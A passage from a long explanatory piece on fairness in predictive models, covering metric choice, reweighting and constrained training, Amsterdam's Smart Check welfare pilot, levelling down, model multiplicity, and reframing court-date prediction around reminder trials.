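They propose choosing a metric in two steps. The evaluator first asks what purpose fairness serves in the setting and picks a specific conception of fairness that suits that purpose, then works out which measurable quantity best matches that conception.

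For the bank, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. A false positive here is a loan the borrower can't repay. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a bank that equalised approval rates sometimes gave a disadvantaged group so many unaffordable loans that the defaults outweighed the benefit of wider access. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp therefore favour equal and ideally low false positive rates. But Rawls's principle concerns how well off people are, so under it, a model with unequal rates would be preferable if it left the poorer group better off.

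Other settings lead to other metrics:

- **Medical diagnosis:** a missed illness is often the most harmful mistake, so false negative rates may matter most. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* compares true positive rates across racial groups for a calculator of children's risk of urinary tract infection, because every child with an infection should have the same chance of being identified.
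- **Hiring:** equality of opportunity means that social background should not affect a person's chances. Testing this requires causal metrics, which ask whether background made a difference. A lottery would give every group equal chances but would ignore merit, so the evaluator also needs a metric for the quality of the procedure.
- **Car insurance:** if people with similar risks should share the cost of bad luck, then customers who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims, whatever their group. This resembles calibration.
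- **Health insurance:** if everyone should share all the risks, premiums should be the same for healthy and ill people.

The two insurance examples also show that this method is limited, because its steps don't determine which conception is right. A car insurer that adopted the second conception would need a different metric. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp concede that this debate will remain difficult, but suggest that evaluators at least state which conception they use and why. This would have helped a little in the COMPAS dispute by moving the argument from whose statistics were correct to what a court owes defendants who will not reoffend.

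*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false positive rates for detention decisions, because each false positive is a person held who would not have offended. It suggests calibration for a score that a doctor compares with a single threshold. Both are sensible starting points, but a court that adopted equal false positive rates would still have to justify treating people with the same estimated risk differently.

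### Using a gap as a reason to investigate

A gap that doesn't establish unfairness still shows an evaluator where to look. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) tested a model that predicts deaths in hospital records. Among Black women insured through Medicare, the public programme mainly for older Americans, the model identified 17 of the 18 who died. Among Black women in the "other insurance" category, it identified 2 of 5. Five deaths are too few to show that the model is worse for the second group, but missing three of them is a good reason to examine those cases and collect more.

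The evaluator's next step depends on the cause of the difference. If the outcome is recorded less accurately for one group, the evaluator should first find a better record. If the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups, the model may lack a feature or need more examples. If differences in circumstances explain the gap, retraining may help little. In district A, the hospital could hire more nurses, and the local authority could try to reduce pollution from the motorway.

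## Correcting a model without changing its purpose

When a gap between groups comes from the model and not from the groups' circumstances, a developer can try to narrow the gap without changing which outcome the model is meant to predict. The developer can change the training data, the training objective or the threshold, or choose a different model that is equally accurate.

### Changing the data, the objective or the threshold

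Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others. Suppose a welfare office has records of 1,000 past investigations, 600 of citizens and 400 of foreigners. Investigators found errors in 240 cases in each group, which is 40% of the citizens and 60% of the foreigners. A common scheme gives an example from group g with outcome y the weight

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

This is the number of such cases there would be if errors were equally common in both groups, divided by the actual number:

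| | Actual cases | Cases if errors were equally common | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, error | 240 | 288 | 1.2 |
| Citizens, no error | 360 | 312 | 0.87 |
| Foreigners, error | 240 | 192 | 0.8 |
| Foreigners, no error | 160 | 208 | 1.3 |

In the weighted data, 48% of each group have errors, so a feature that only indicates foreign nationality no longer predicts errors. The office needs people's nationality to train the model but not to run it. The weights equalise only the recorded base rates, so the model's error rates may still differ between groups. If the 60% partly reflects investigators' prejudice, the weights offset some of that prejudice but don't correct any individual record. If it reflects a real difference, the model loses useful information.

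Constrained training puts the gap into the objective. If L is the loss and R is the rate that should be similar in groups A and B, such as the false positive rate, the developer looks for the model f that will

minimise E[L(f(X), Y)] subject to |R_A(f) − R_B(f)| ≤ ε

The developer has to choose the rate and the largest acceptable gap, ε, and needs enough examples from each group to estimate the rate. With few examples, a model can meet the limit in the training data and exceed it on new cases. The constraint also protects only the groups that the developer lists.

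Worst-group training drops the comparison between groups and concentrates on whichever group has the highest average loss:

minimise max over g of E[L(f(X), Y) | G = g]

Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and another is wrong about 27% and 28%. Choosing the model with the lower worst-group error means choosing the second, even though it raises group A's error by 17 percentage points to reduce group B's by two. This method also works badly if one group's outcomes are inherently hard to predict or badly recorded, because that group's loss stays highest whatever the developer does, and improvements for everyone else don't affect the result.

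Setting a separate threshold for each group is the simplest correction, since it works on a finished model. But the organisation must know each person's group when it makes the decision, and treating people with the same score unequally, as in the COMPAS example, is legally contentious in some settings.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighting on Smart Check, a model that screened real welfare applications. The city started designing it in 2019, the year the scandal over wrongly accused Dutch parents broke. It wanted to show that a city could screen applications fairly, and it gave journalists unusual access. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Privacy law barred officials from sharing individual records, so they ran the journalists' tests on the city's data and returned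 the totals. Lighthouse also reported the story with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, and be less biased than its caseworkers. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city forecast that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

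The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets staff see how each feature affected a score. It learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was open to interpretation. The 15 features included previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcode that might stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 were sent for investigation.

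The joint report *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) describes the consultation. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The council's comments persuaded the city to use fewer features and drop age, but after six months the council stopped taking part. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, which it considered disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

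For its first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-investigate those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

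These comparisons use the city's chosen metric, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It chose this "false positive share" to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports computed several metrics for the original model:

| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
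| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last metric, the model was worse for Dutch applicants. The gap also looks smaller by the city's metric, the false positive share, than by the false positive rate. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones were worth investigating, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. Even if the city had equalised the false positive share, non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would have been about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as their Dutch counterparts.

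The city then reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality, in the same direction as in the table of weights above. The gap between those two groups in false positive share almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than others, and this disparity also grew. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

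### The live pilot

The reweighted model scored nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The comparison with caseworkers is less certain than the joint report suggests. That report describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse's analysis says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city couldn't compare the model's biases with the caseworkers' during the pilot. The city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes an employee checking the model's label before any full investigation. This check would have limited the harm from a wrong flag, but it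 isn't an independent screening of the same applications.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. Staff had wanted about another year to improve the algorithm. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and had forecast that a working model would recover that amount in under three months.

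### What went wrong, and what critics opposed anyway

The model probably flagged too many applications because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. If the true shares were 50% in training and 7% in live use, and applications that were and weren't worth investigating otherwise looked the same as before, an application with a score of 0.56 would have had only about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

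The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The live applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, the weights may have overcorrected, and some of the reversal may have been chance. If half of 1,600 applicants were women, a 22% difference would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged at least around 320 people, a fifth of all applicants. The pilot may therefore have been too small to show either that the model was biased against women or that it was fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

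More data could have settled that question, but it would not have satisfied all of the project's opponents. The Participation Council objected to scoring every applicant to find the 3% who were committing fraud, and a more accurate model would still have done that. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He also asked why the city didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

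De Zwart also objected on statistical grounds that reweighting by nationality could leave a bias against migrant women, and that correcting that bias could leave one against migrant women in certain postcodes. This is a limit of the method, but it isn't an argument against predicting fraud as such, because caseworkers can also have hidden biases against small groups.

When the city stopped the pilot, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so. She objected to the city's priorities, a disagreement that a fairness metric can't settle. She thought the city should have dealt with rising living costs and its distrust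 of people on welfare.

### Levelling down

Another weakness of Amsterdam's metric was that a city could equalise the false positive share by wrongly investigating more Dutch people, without wrongly investigating fewer migrants. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this "levelling down" and argues that many common fairness methods cause it. Philosophers have long raised the same objection to valuing equality for its own sake, since blinding everyone who can see would also make people equal.

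Constrained training can level down because it closes a gap in whichever way adds least to the total loss. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 people in each of two groups for a disease, and 100 people in each group have it. The model works less well for group B, perhaps because few of the training examples came from that group. The hospital wants equal true positive rates and can get them in two ways:

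| | Group A: cases found | Group A: false alarms | Group B: cases found | Group B: false alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 140 |
| Find more cases in group B | 90 | 50 | 90 | 250 | 320 |
| Find fewer cases in group A | 70 | 35 | 70 | 50 | 145 |

If the training objective counts every mistake equally, the last option scores much better than the others. It satisfies the constraint exactly and adds only five mistakes, but the hospital now misses 20 more sick people in group A and finds no more in group B. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy and the gap between groups would see accuracy fall from 93% to 92.75% and the gap fall from 20 percentage points to zero.

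Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace the limit on the gap with a minimum for every group:

R_g(f) ≥ r for every group g

With r set at 90% for the true positive rate, only the second option is acceptable. It helps group B but causes 200 more false alarms in that group. If a false alarm leads to a repeat blood test, the hospital should probably accept this, but if it leads to surgery, it probably shouldn't. It may be better to collect more data from group B, so that the model can find more of the group's cases without so many false alarms.

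Lowering one group's figures isn't always levelling down in this sense. If a programme has 100 places and gives ten fewer to group A, ten more people from group B can join. The objection is strongest where one group's loss benefits no one else, as in diagnosis. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down might sometimes be justified, but find that researchers seldom do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it.

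### Searching among equally accurate models

Unlike the model assumed in the levelling-down example, the original model is often not the best available, so an improvement in one place need not make something else worse. Many models can be about equally accurate on the same task and still make different predictions about individuals, which researchers call model multiplicity. If one of them has a smaller gap between groups, a developer can use it with little or no loss of accuracy. This matters in American discrimination law, under which a firm can be liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative that serves its business equally well.

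Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, explain why a small loss of accuracy can allow many decisions to change. Suppose a bank approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay, and p is an applicant's true probability of repaying. Reversing the decision on that applicant lowers the expected number of correct decisions by |2p − 1|. The loss is 0.9 for an applicant with p = 0.95, but only 0.04 for one with p = 0.52. A bank with 10,000 applicants could therefore reverse its decisions on 100 applicants with p = 0.52 and lose 0.04 percentage points of expected accuracy.

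The search then becomes the constrained problem turned round:

minimise |R_A(f) − R_B(f)| subject to accuracy(f) ≥ best accuracy − ε

Dai and colleagues solved this problem on three standard datasets. On German credit records and American health records, they could give both groups the same rate of positive predictions while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On Adult, a dataset about income, accuracy fell by slightly more than two points.

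These results show what is possible in principle, but ordinary training may not produce such models. To equalise rates of positive predictions, the best solution reverses the most borderline approvals in one group and the most borderline refusals in the other. This in effect sets a separate threshold for each group, which raises the same legal problem. It can also level down. If the most borderline decisions were all approvals in the better-off group, the bank would close the gap by refusing those applicants and lending to nobody new.

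A firm can train many models without using group membership and only afterwards check each one for a gap in selection rates between groups. Retraining with a different random seed or a different split of the data often changes the result. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained thousands of models with each of three standard methods on three public datasets. The gap often varied by about 20% between the most and least equal models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. The clearest exception was one method on mortgage data, where the most equal model might be about 5% less accurate.

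Sceptics object that such a search need never end, since the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues treat this as a question of cost. If training another model costs c, and each unit by which the gap shrinks is worth b, the firm can stop when

expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ c / b

The firm can't know the left-hand side exactly, but it can put a limit on it. If all the models come from the same random process, the chance that the hundredth beats the previous 99 is on average about 1 in 100. If the smallest gap so far is 5 percentage points, the hundredth model can't improve on it by more than 5 points, so the expected gain is at most about 0.05 points. The paper's procedure uses a more cautious version of this reasoning, which a firm could show a court as evidence that it had searched long enough. In the paper's tests, the gain from each new model fell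 to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. Renting the computing time for all the experiments would have cost about $165.

A real lender's search would cost more and might find less. The researchers trained on samples of only 3,000 records, whereas lenders may have millions, and models trained on more data tend to differ less. Dai and colleagues also got mixed results from random search, which found less than deliberate search did. On the German credit data, random search could cut the gap by 46% with a loss of two points of accuracy, but deliberate search removed the whole gap with a smaller loss.

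Multiplicity is also a problem for the people a model evaluates. If two equally accurate models make different predictions about an applicant, the decision depends on which one the bank happened to pick. Even models that make identical predictions can rely on different features. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models that made the same prediction in every case, although gender influenced one and the other relied on features such as income and tax history. Comparing their accuracy and the gaps between groups would not have revealed the difference.

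The evidence shows that a firm can't assume its first model's gap is necessary for accuracy. Retraining a model a few dozen times on a small dataset takes little enough computation that a firm with a large gap should try it, as long as it also checks that no group is made worse off without anyone benefiting. But the firm can only compare models on the data it has. Amsterdam's reweighted model would have passed such a comparison, but its advantage disappeared on new applicants.

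## Methods for revising the problem framing

Reweighting data or retraining a model can't fix a project that predicts the wrong outcome or serves the wrong decision. Researchers have developed several methods for revising these choices, but each covers only part of the process. The table puts the parts in a workable order and applies them to models that some American courts use to predict which released defendants will miss a hearing. A judge can order the arrest of a defendant who misses one.

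| Step | Question for the team | Missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| State the decision and who bears its errors | What will someone do because of the prediction? | A judge may jail a person who would have come |
| Compare several targets | Which recorded outcomes could stand for the construct? | Any missed date, an arrest warrant, or deliberate flight |
| Test validity | Does the record match the construct for everyone the model will assess? | Courts never learn whether the people they jailed would have come |
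| Ask whether prediction is needed | Could a rule, a lottery or help for everybody do as well? | Text a reminder to every defendant |
| Fix metrics and stopping conditions | What result would end the project? | Reminders alone bring missed dates below an agreed level |
| Reopen the framing after deployment | What has changed since training? | Reminders have lowered the risk the model learned |

### Stating the decision and who bears its errors

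A goal such as "allocate surgery better" doesn't show who would be harmed by a mistake. Wang and colleagues, critics of predictive optimization, examine a proposal by economists to predict which patients would die within a year of a hip or knee replacement and give their operations to others. By the economists' figures, reallocating the riskiest 10% of operations would prevent 10,512 futile ones but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. For every futile operation avoided, almost four people would wait because of a mistaken prediction. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can decide whether that is acceptable without hearing from patients.

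*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) gives public agencies 132 questions to discuss before deciding whether to build a model. The questions cover the tool's goals and intended use, its social and legal effects, the limits of the data and models, and how the agency would govern it. The researchers developed them over eight months with 32 people from four American agencies and three community groups, including agency leaders, developers, frontline workers and advocates. Participants were drawn to questions about where these groups might disagree, such as what problem the tool should solve and what would count as a fair decision. Most other toolkits are based on the assumption that the agency will build the tool, so they can help improve it but seldom lead anyone to drop it.

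In community-based system dynamics, which Donald Martin and colleagues proposed for machine learning in 2020, people whom developers usually leave out help draw a diagram of a problem's causes. Arrows show which factors raise or lower others. Participants look for feedback loops, and modellers can then add quantities and simulate the result. Defendants might draw a loop in which a missed hearing leads to a warrant, the warrant to jail, and jail to a lost job, after which they can't afford the journey to the next hearing. A dataset with one row per defendant and no record of lost jobs would not contain that loop. The diagram only records what participants believe, so each arrow needs evidence, and the accuracy of a simulation depends on the numbers people put into it.

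### Comparing targets and testing their validity

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) suggest that a team imagine an oracle who could answer any question about the future. The team writes down what it would ask, then compares those questions with the outcomes it has on record. The exercise belongs to a five-part set of questions, which the researchers illustrate with hotline reports of child neglect. The table gives the first four parts, and the fifth weighs validity against other considerations, such as efficiency.

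| Part | What the team writes down | Child welfare example |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Its aim, its criteria and the decisions around it | A call worker decides whether to investigate a report |
| Construct validity | The oracle question and the closest recorded outcomes | "Will this child suffer harm or neglect in the next year?" Records show later reports and removals from home |
| Internal validity | Features with a plausible causal link to the outcome, and the evidence for it | Earlier findings of neglect may raise the risk, and regular care from a grandmother may lower it |
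| External validity | Who is in the data, and whom the model will assess | The data cover one state's reports from 2015 to 2020 |

Both recorded outcomes in the example have faults. The agency observes for every case whether the family is reported to the hotline again, but a report can occur without any harm, and poor families and families of colour are more likely to be reported whatever the true risk. Removal of a child from home is more serious, but the agency observes it only after an investigation, so the data don't show which of the families it didn't investigate would have had a child removed.

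Evidence from outside the agency can help test the choice of target. Researchers defended removal from home as the target for a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by showing that children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury. This supports the target in general, but the same score could still mean different levels of danger in different groups.

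The external validity question also affects the metrics. In consumer lending, Coston and others found that gaps between groups looked smaller among applicants a bank had approved than among all applicants. The bank would need to estimate performance for everyone who applies, because the model will assess them all.

Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, applied an 11-question checklist to four models that predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They found the target questionable in all four, because a return to hospital measures how much care people use, which depends on insurance and access as well as illness. None of the published tests they found had compared the models' performance for Black and White patients. They identified both problems from published documents, without access to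 patient data.

When a team has several candidate labels but little data, it can try AEquity, a tool from Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. The idea is that a good label should pick out similar patients in each group. For each label, the tool takes the Black patients and the White patients marked as high-risk and trains a small network on each group to compress the records and reconstruct them. It tracks how the reconstruction error falls as the sample grows, and from that curve estimates how many records a model would need to learn the group's patterns:

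AEq = log₂(estimated number of records needed)

The researchers used the tool to compare health costs and chronic conditions as measures of need, using 1,024 patients (3% of the data). With total costs as the label, the AEq values of high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), which means one group needed about 39% more records than the other (2^0.47 ≈ 1.39). Avoidable costs also produced a significant difference. With chronic conditions, the interval was −0.04 to 0.16, so any difference was much smaller and could have been zero.

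AEquity therefore favoured the label that earlier research had already shown to be better. This is encouraging, but a case where nobody knew the answer would be a harder test. The tool also compares how difficult the groups' records are to learn, not how ill the patients are, so two groups could have equal values even if one was much sicker. AEquity can, with little effort, give an early warning before the hospital collects more data or trains a full model.

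If an AI agent writes the code, the analyst has to communicate these decisions to it. Zhang and Coston propose guidelines for writing the request, checking the target and the estimation procedure, and identifying the assumptions behind them. When predicting missed court dates, the analyst should at least mention that judges jailed some past defendants, who therefore had no chance to miss a hearing, and then check which defendants the code uses to train the model. Zhang and Coston base their advice on tests of decision dependency, the problem in this example. A biased proxy is harder to fix. They have not tested whether the guidelines improve analysts' work.

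### Asking whether prediction is needed

Wang and colleagues list 27 questions for developers, two to five for each of the seven flaws they identify. In their view, developers who can't answer them satisfactorily should not go ahead. Campaigners and journalists can put the same questions to an agency that has already bought a predictive system.

The researchers also discuss alternatives to prediction. An institution can sometimes make the resource less scarce, so that it no longer has to choose who gets it. If it can't, it can draw lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard, which suits research grants but not bail. It can also sort people into broad categories. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, the United States gave priority to health workers and older people, among others, instead of ranking each person by predicted risk of death. People could see roughly when their turn would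 come and argue about whether essential workers should go before older people.

Categories are crude, as Wang and colleagues accept, and well-organised groups may lobby for higher priority. An individual ranking might also have identified some younger people at very high risk whom the categories missed. The case for categories is strongest when the public needs to debate who deserves priority, because with a model, the choice of target would settle that question.

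### Missed court dates as a risk or as a problem to solve

A court can treat a missed hearing as a risk that some defendants pose or as a problem that many of them need help to avoid. The two framings lead to different data, decisions and tests:

| | Predict and detain | Help people attend |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who is likely to miss court? | Why do people miss court, and what would change that? |
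| Quantity to estimate | Chance of a missed date | Difference that the help makes |
| Action | Jail or bail | A clearer form, a text message or a lift |
| Typical mistake | Someone who would have come sits in jail | Someone gets a text they didn't need |
| Test of success | Accuracy or AUC | Fewer missed dates and jailings in a trial |

Courts usually assume that people who miss a hearing chose to, so they rely on penalties. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane et al., 2020) tested whether many people simply overlook or forget the date. The researchers worked with New York City to redesign the summons form for minor offences such as disorderly conduct, for which about 40% of people failed to appear. The old form put the court date near the bottom, below details such as the defendant's height and hair colour, and mentioned arrest warrants only on the back. The new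 form put the date and place at the top and the warrant warning on the front.

Police officers switched to the new form in 2016 as their pads of old forms ran out or supervisors handed out new ones. The researchers compared the last people who got an old form from each officer with the first who got a new one. Missed court dates fell by 6.2 percentage points, from 47%. In a separate experiment, 38% of people who had looked at the new form could recall the court date shortly afterwards, compared with 19% for the old form.

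Fishbane et al. then ran a randomised trial with 23,243 defendants who had given a phone number. Those in the text groups got messages seven days, three days and one day before the hearing:

| Message | Missed court | Change from control |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 37.9% | |
| Date, place and advice on making a plan | 31.9% | −6.0 points |
| Date, place and the threat of a warrant | 29.0% | −8.9 points |
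| A mix of the two | 28.0% | −9.9 points |

On average, texts reduced missed court dates by 8 percentage points, more than the new form did. But only about 11% of defendants gave a phone number, so the texts lowered the citywide rate by about 0.9 points (11% of 8). The redesigned form probably prevented far more missed dates because everyone received it. The researchers estimate the two changes together led to 30,000 fewer arrest warrants over three years.

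People rarely go to jail before trial for offences this minor, so we can learn little about detention from the New York results. *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 5,709 public defender clients in Santa Clara County, California, who faced charges as serious as felonies. Half of them, chosen at random, got reminders on the same schedule as in New York, in Spanish or Vietnamese if needed.

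| Outcome | No reminders | Reminders | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant at the first hearing | 12.1% | 9.7% | 2.5 points (0.9 to 4.1) |
| Any warrant during the trial | 20.7% | 17.6% | 3.1 points (1.1 to 5.1) |
| Jailed on such a warrant | 6.6% | 5.2% | 1.4 points (0.2 to 2.6) |

A reduction of 1.4 points means one fewer person jailed for every 71 who get reminders. The messages cost about 60 cents per person per case, so preventing one jailing costs about $43, or from $23 to $300 given the uncertainty. This is very cheap, though it leaves out the cost of setting up the system.

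Earlier trials were less consistent. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list five, including the one in New York. Two found clear reductions in missed court dates. The results of the other three could have been due to chance; two found smaller reductions, and one found slightly more warrants among people who got texts. Reminders probably work, but their effect seems to vary a good deal from place to place.

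Text reminders also leave most of the problem of missed court dates unsolved. About four in five of the warrants at first hearings in Santa Clara would have been issued even with reminders, and a text can't provide childcare or bus fare. Neither trial compared reminders with detention, so the results don't show that a court could safely release everyone it now holds. However, both trials show that a meaningful share of missed dates aren't deliberate, and a judge who relies on a risk score alone can't tell which are deliberate.

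Prediction might still be useful in the second framing. Texts cost only 60 cents each, so it makes no sense to build a model to choose who gets one. But a court with money for only 100 lifts or a few case managers has to choose who gets help, and a model could estimate who would attend only with that help. If the model made a mistake, the court would waste a lift instead of jailing someone needlessly.

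### Setting limits before training

A team that has decided to go ahead should write down what would make it stop, because by the time results arrive it will have money and reputations at stake. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) adapts a method from industries such as nuclear power, where companies have to argue in writing that a system is safe. The team states a claim and gives the argument and evidence for it, adding to the document as the project goes on. Burr and Leslie prefer this to audits, which they think tend to come too late to change much.

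Suppose a court claimed that "detaining the people this model flags will prevent more harm than it causes". The model's AUC would support only the claim that it can rank defendants. The court would also need evidence about what detention does to people and whether reminders would have worked for them. If it had none, anyone who read the document could see that, but they would need some authority to act on it.

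Checking a stopping condition can take little work. Kawakami and colleagues describe a fraud detection system at Michigan's unemployment agency that wrongly flagged over 90% of its cases. The agency discovered this only after using the system for more than two years. If it had agreed to investigate 20 randomly chosen flags in the first month and to stop if more than half were wrong, a system with 90% of its flags wrong would have had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing.

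Coston and colleagues warn that checklists can discourage teams from questioning whether to use a model. A team that asks only whether it has completed every step before release has already assumed that it will release the model, and staff may brush their doubts aside to finish the list. The researchers recommend asking whether a model is appropriate in the setting at all.

### Reopening the framing after deployment

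A framing that was right at the start can become outdated. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that many courts' risk models were trained on data from defendants who got no court-date reminders. If reminders cut everyone's risk by a fifth, a person scored at 20% has a 16% chance of missing court. A judge who trusted the score would detain some people for a risk that the court had already reduced. A court that introduces reminders should therefore reconsider its model, even if nobody has complained about it.

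*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) recommends that when a deployed model treats groups unequally, teams look for the cause across the whole pipeline, from the choice of target to the use of the predictions. The team lists choices that could have produced the gap, changes one, retrains and tests the model, and repeats until the result is satisfactory. Adding a fairness constraint instead can hide a bad target without replacing it. The paper also offers a first version of "pipeline cards" to help teams apply the approach.

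A survey of fairness research found that most effort had gone into statistical modelling and comparatively little into problem framing or monitoring after deployment. The researchers therefore present their work as an agenda, since teams still lack tools for much of what it recommends.

A dispute over the American lender Upstart shows why speed matters. In 2020, the company agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to let a law firm investigate its lending model. The firm found a relevant gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants. It then trained models on different combinations of features and found one that had a smaller gap but performed somewhat worse. By the time it finished, Upstart had updated its model. Black and colleagues think a search for causes beyond the features might have been faster, which is plausible but untested.

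### Evidence that these methods change projects

There is good evidence that framing matters, but very little that these methods improve it. Kawakami and colleagues described how the guidebook was designed, and the partner agencies were still planning pilots when the paper came out. The paper also cites research suggesting that organisations seldom adopt responsible AI toolkits. Coston and colleagues call their own questions a "skeleton" that needs work with practitioners. Researchers tested AEquity on existing data, and the people who wrote the readmission checklist applied it themselves to a hypothetical hospital.

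Knowing about the problem doesn't seem to be enough. Black and colleagues gave 37 graduate students with some machine learning training a 45-minute lecture on how choices along the pipeline cause harm. In the exercise that followed, some members of a team working on organ transplants wanted to predict who *should* receive an organ, while others wanted to predict who *would*. Another team blamed unequal treatment of Black families on a tool's use of only three racial categories, though the researchers saw no plausible way that could have caused it. The exercise was short and had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether a structured list of questions would have helped.

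Most known cases of successful reframing came about without a guidebook. The maker of the health-cost algorithm worked on a new target after outside researchers showed it the racial gap. New York's reminders came from researchers and officials who had a hunch about forgetfulness. These cases show that reframing can work, but not that a guidebook would have led anyone to it.

An agency that receives many proposals could test this by requiring the questions for a random half of them and comparing how many proposals in each half changed target or ended early. It would also have to check whether the changes were improvements, because a procedure that ended every project would produce a high count.

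### Who takes part, and who can stop a project

Developers often can't guess what the people affected would say. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting, for example, eight weeks for a human to decide a benefit claim and getting a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. People who received benefits were more reluctant to accept the AI than people who didn't.

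Those who didn't receive benefits also overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, even when paid for accurate guesses. Trust rose only slightly when the researchers told participants that they could appeal to a human. An agency therefore can't assume that an appeals process will gain the trust of the people its model assesses.

An average can hide disagreement between groups. If 60% of people without benefits and 30% of benefit recipients accepted an AI system, and recipients made up a fifth of the population, a representative poll would find 54% in favour. The agency could truthfully report majority support even though most recipients, the people using the system, rejected it.

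The surveys were about hypothetical choices involving speed and error, so they don't show what target recipients would choose in practice or whether consulting them would lead to a better choice. But they are good evidence that developers should ask recipients directly instead of imagining their answers.

Consulting affected people may still not give them much say. Amsterdam ran its pilot over the Participation Council's opposition. Participation that mainly makes a project look responsible is often called *ethics washing*. As one remedy, *Deciding how to respond* (2025) proposes that organisers record, before discussion starts, how much authority the group has and why they chose its members, and then keep a log of the arguments and counterarguments. These records don't force an agency to listen, but they help outsiders see when it has ignored an objection.

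Answering 132 questions also takes too long for a trivial model. Wang and colleagues would ask for more justification when the decision has severe consequences, imposes a burden, comes from a government, or leaves people without an alternative. By that standard, a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday could skip most of the process, but a court that jails people could not. Amsterdam's €500,000 project suggests that for high-stakes systems, a few months of discussion could easily cost less than a failed pilot.

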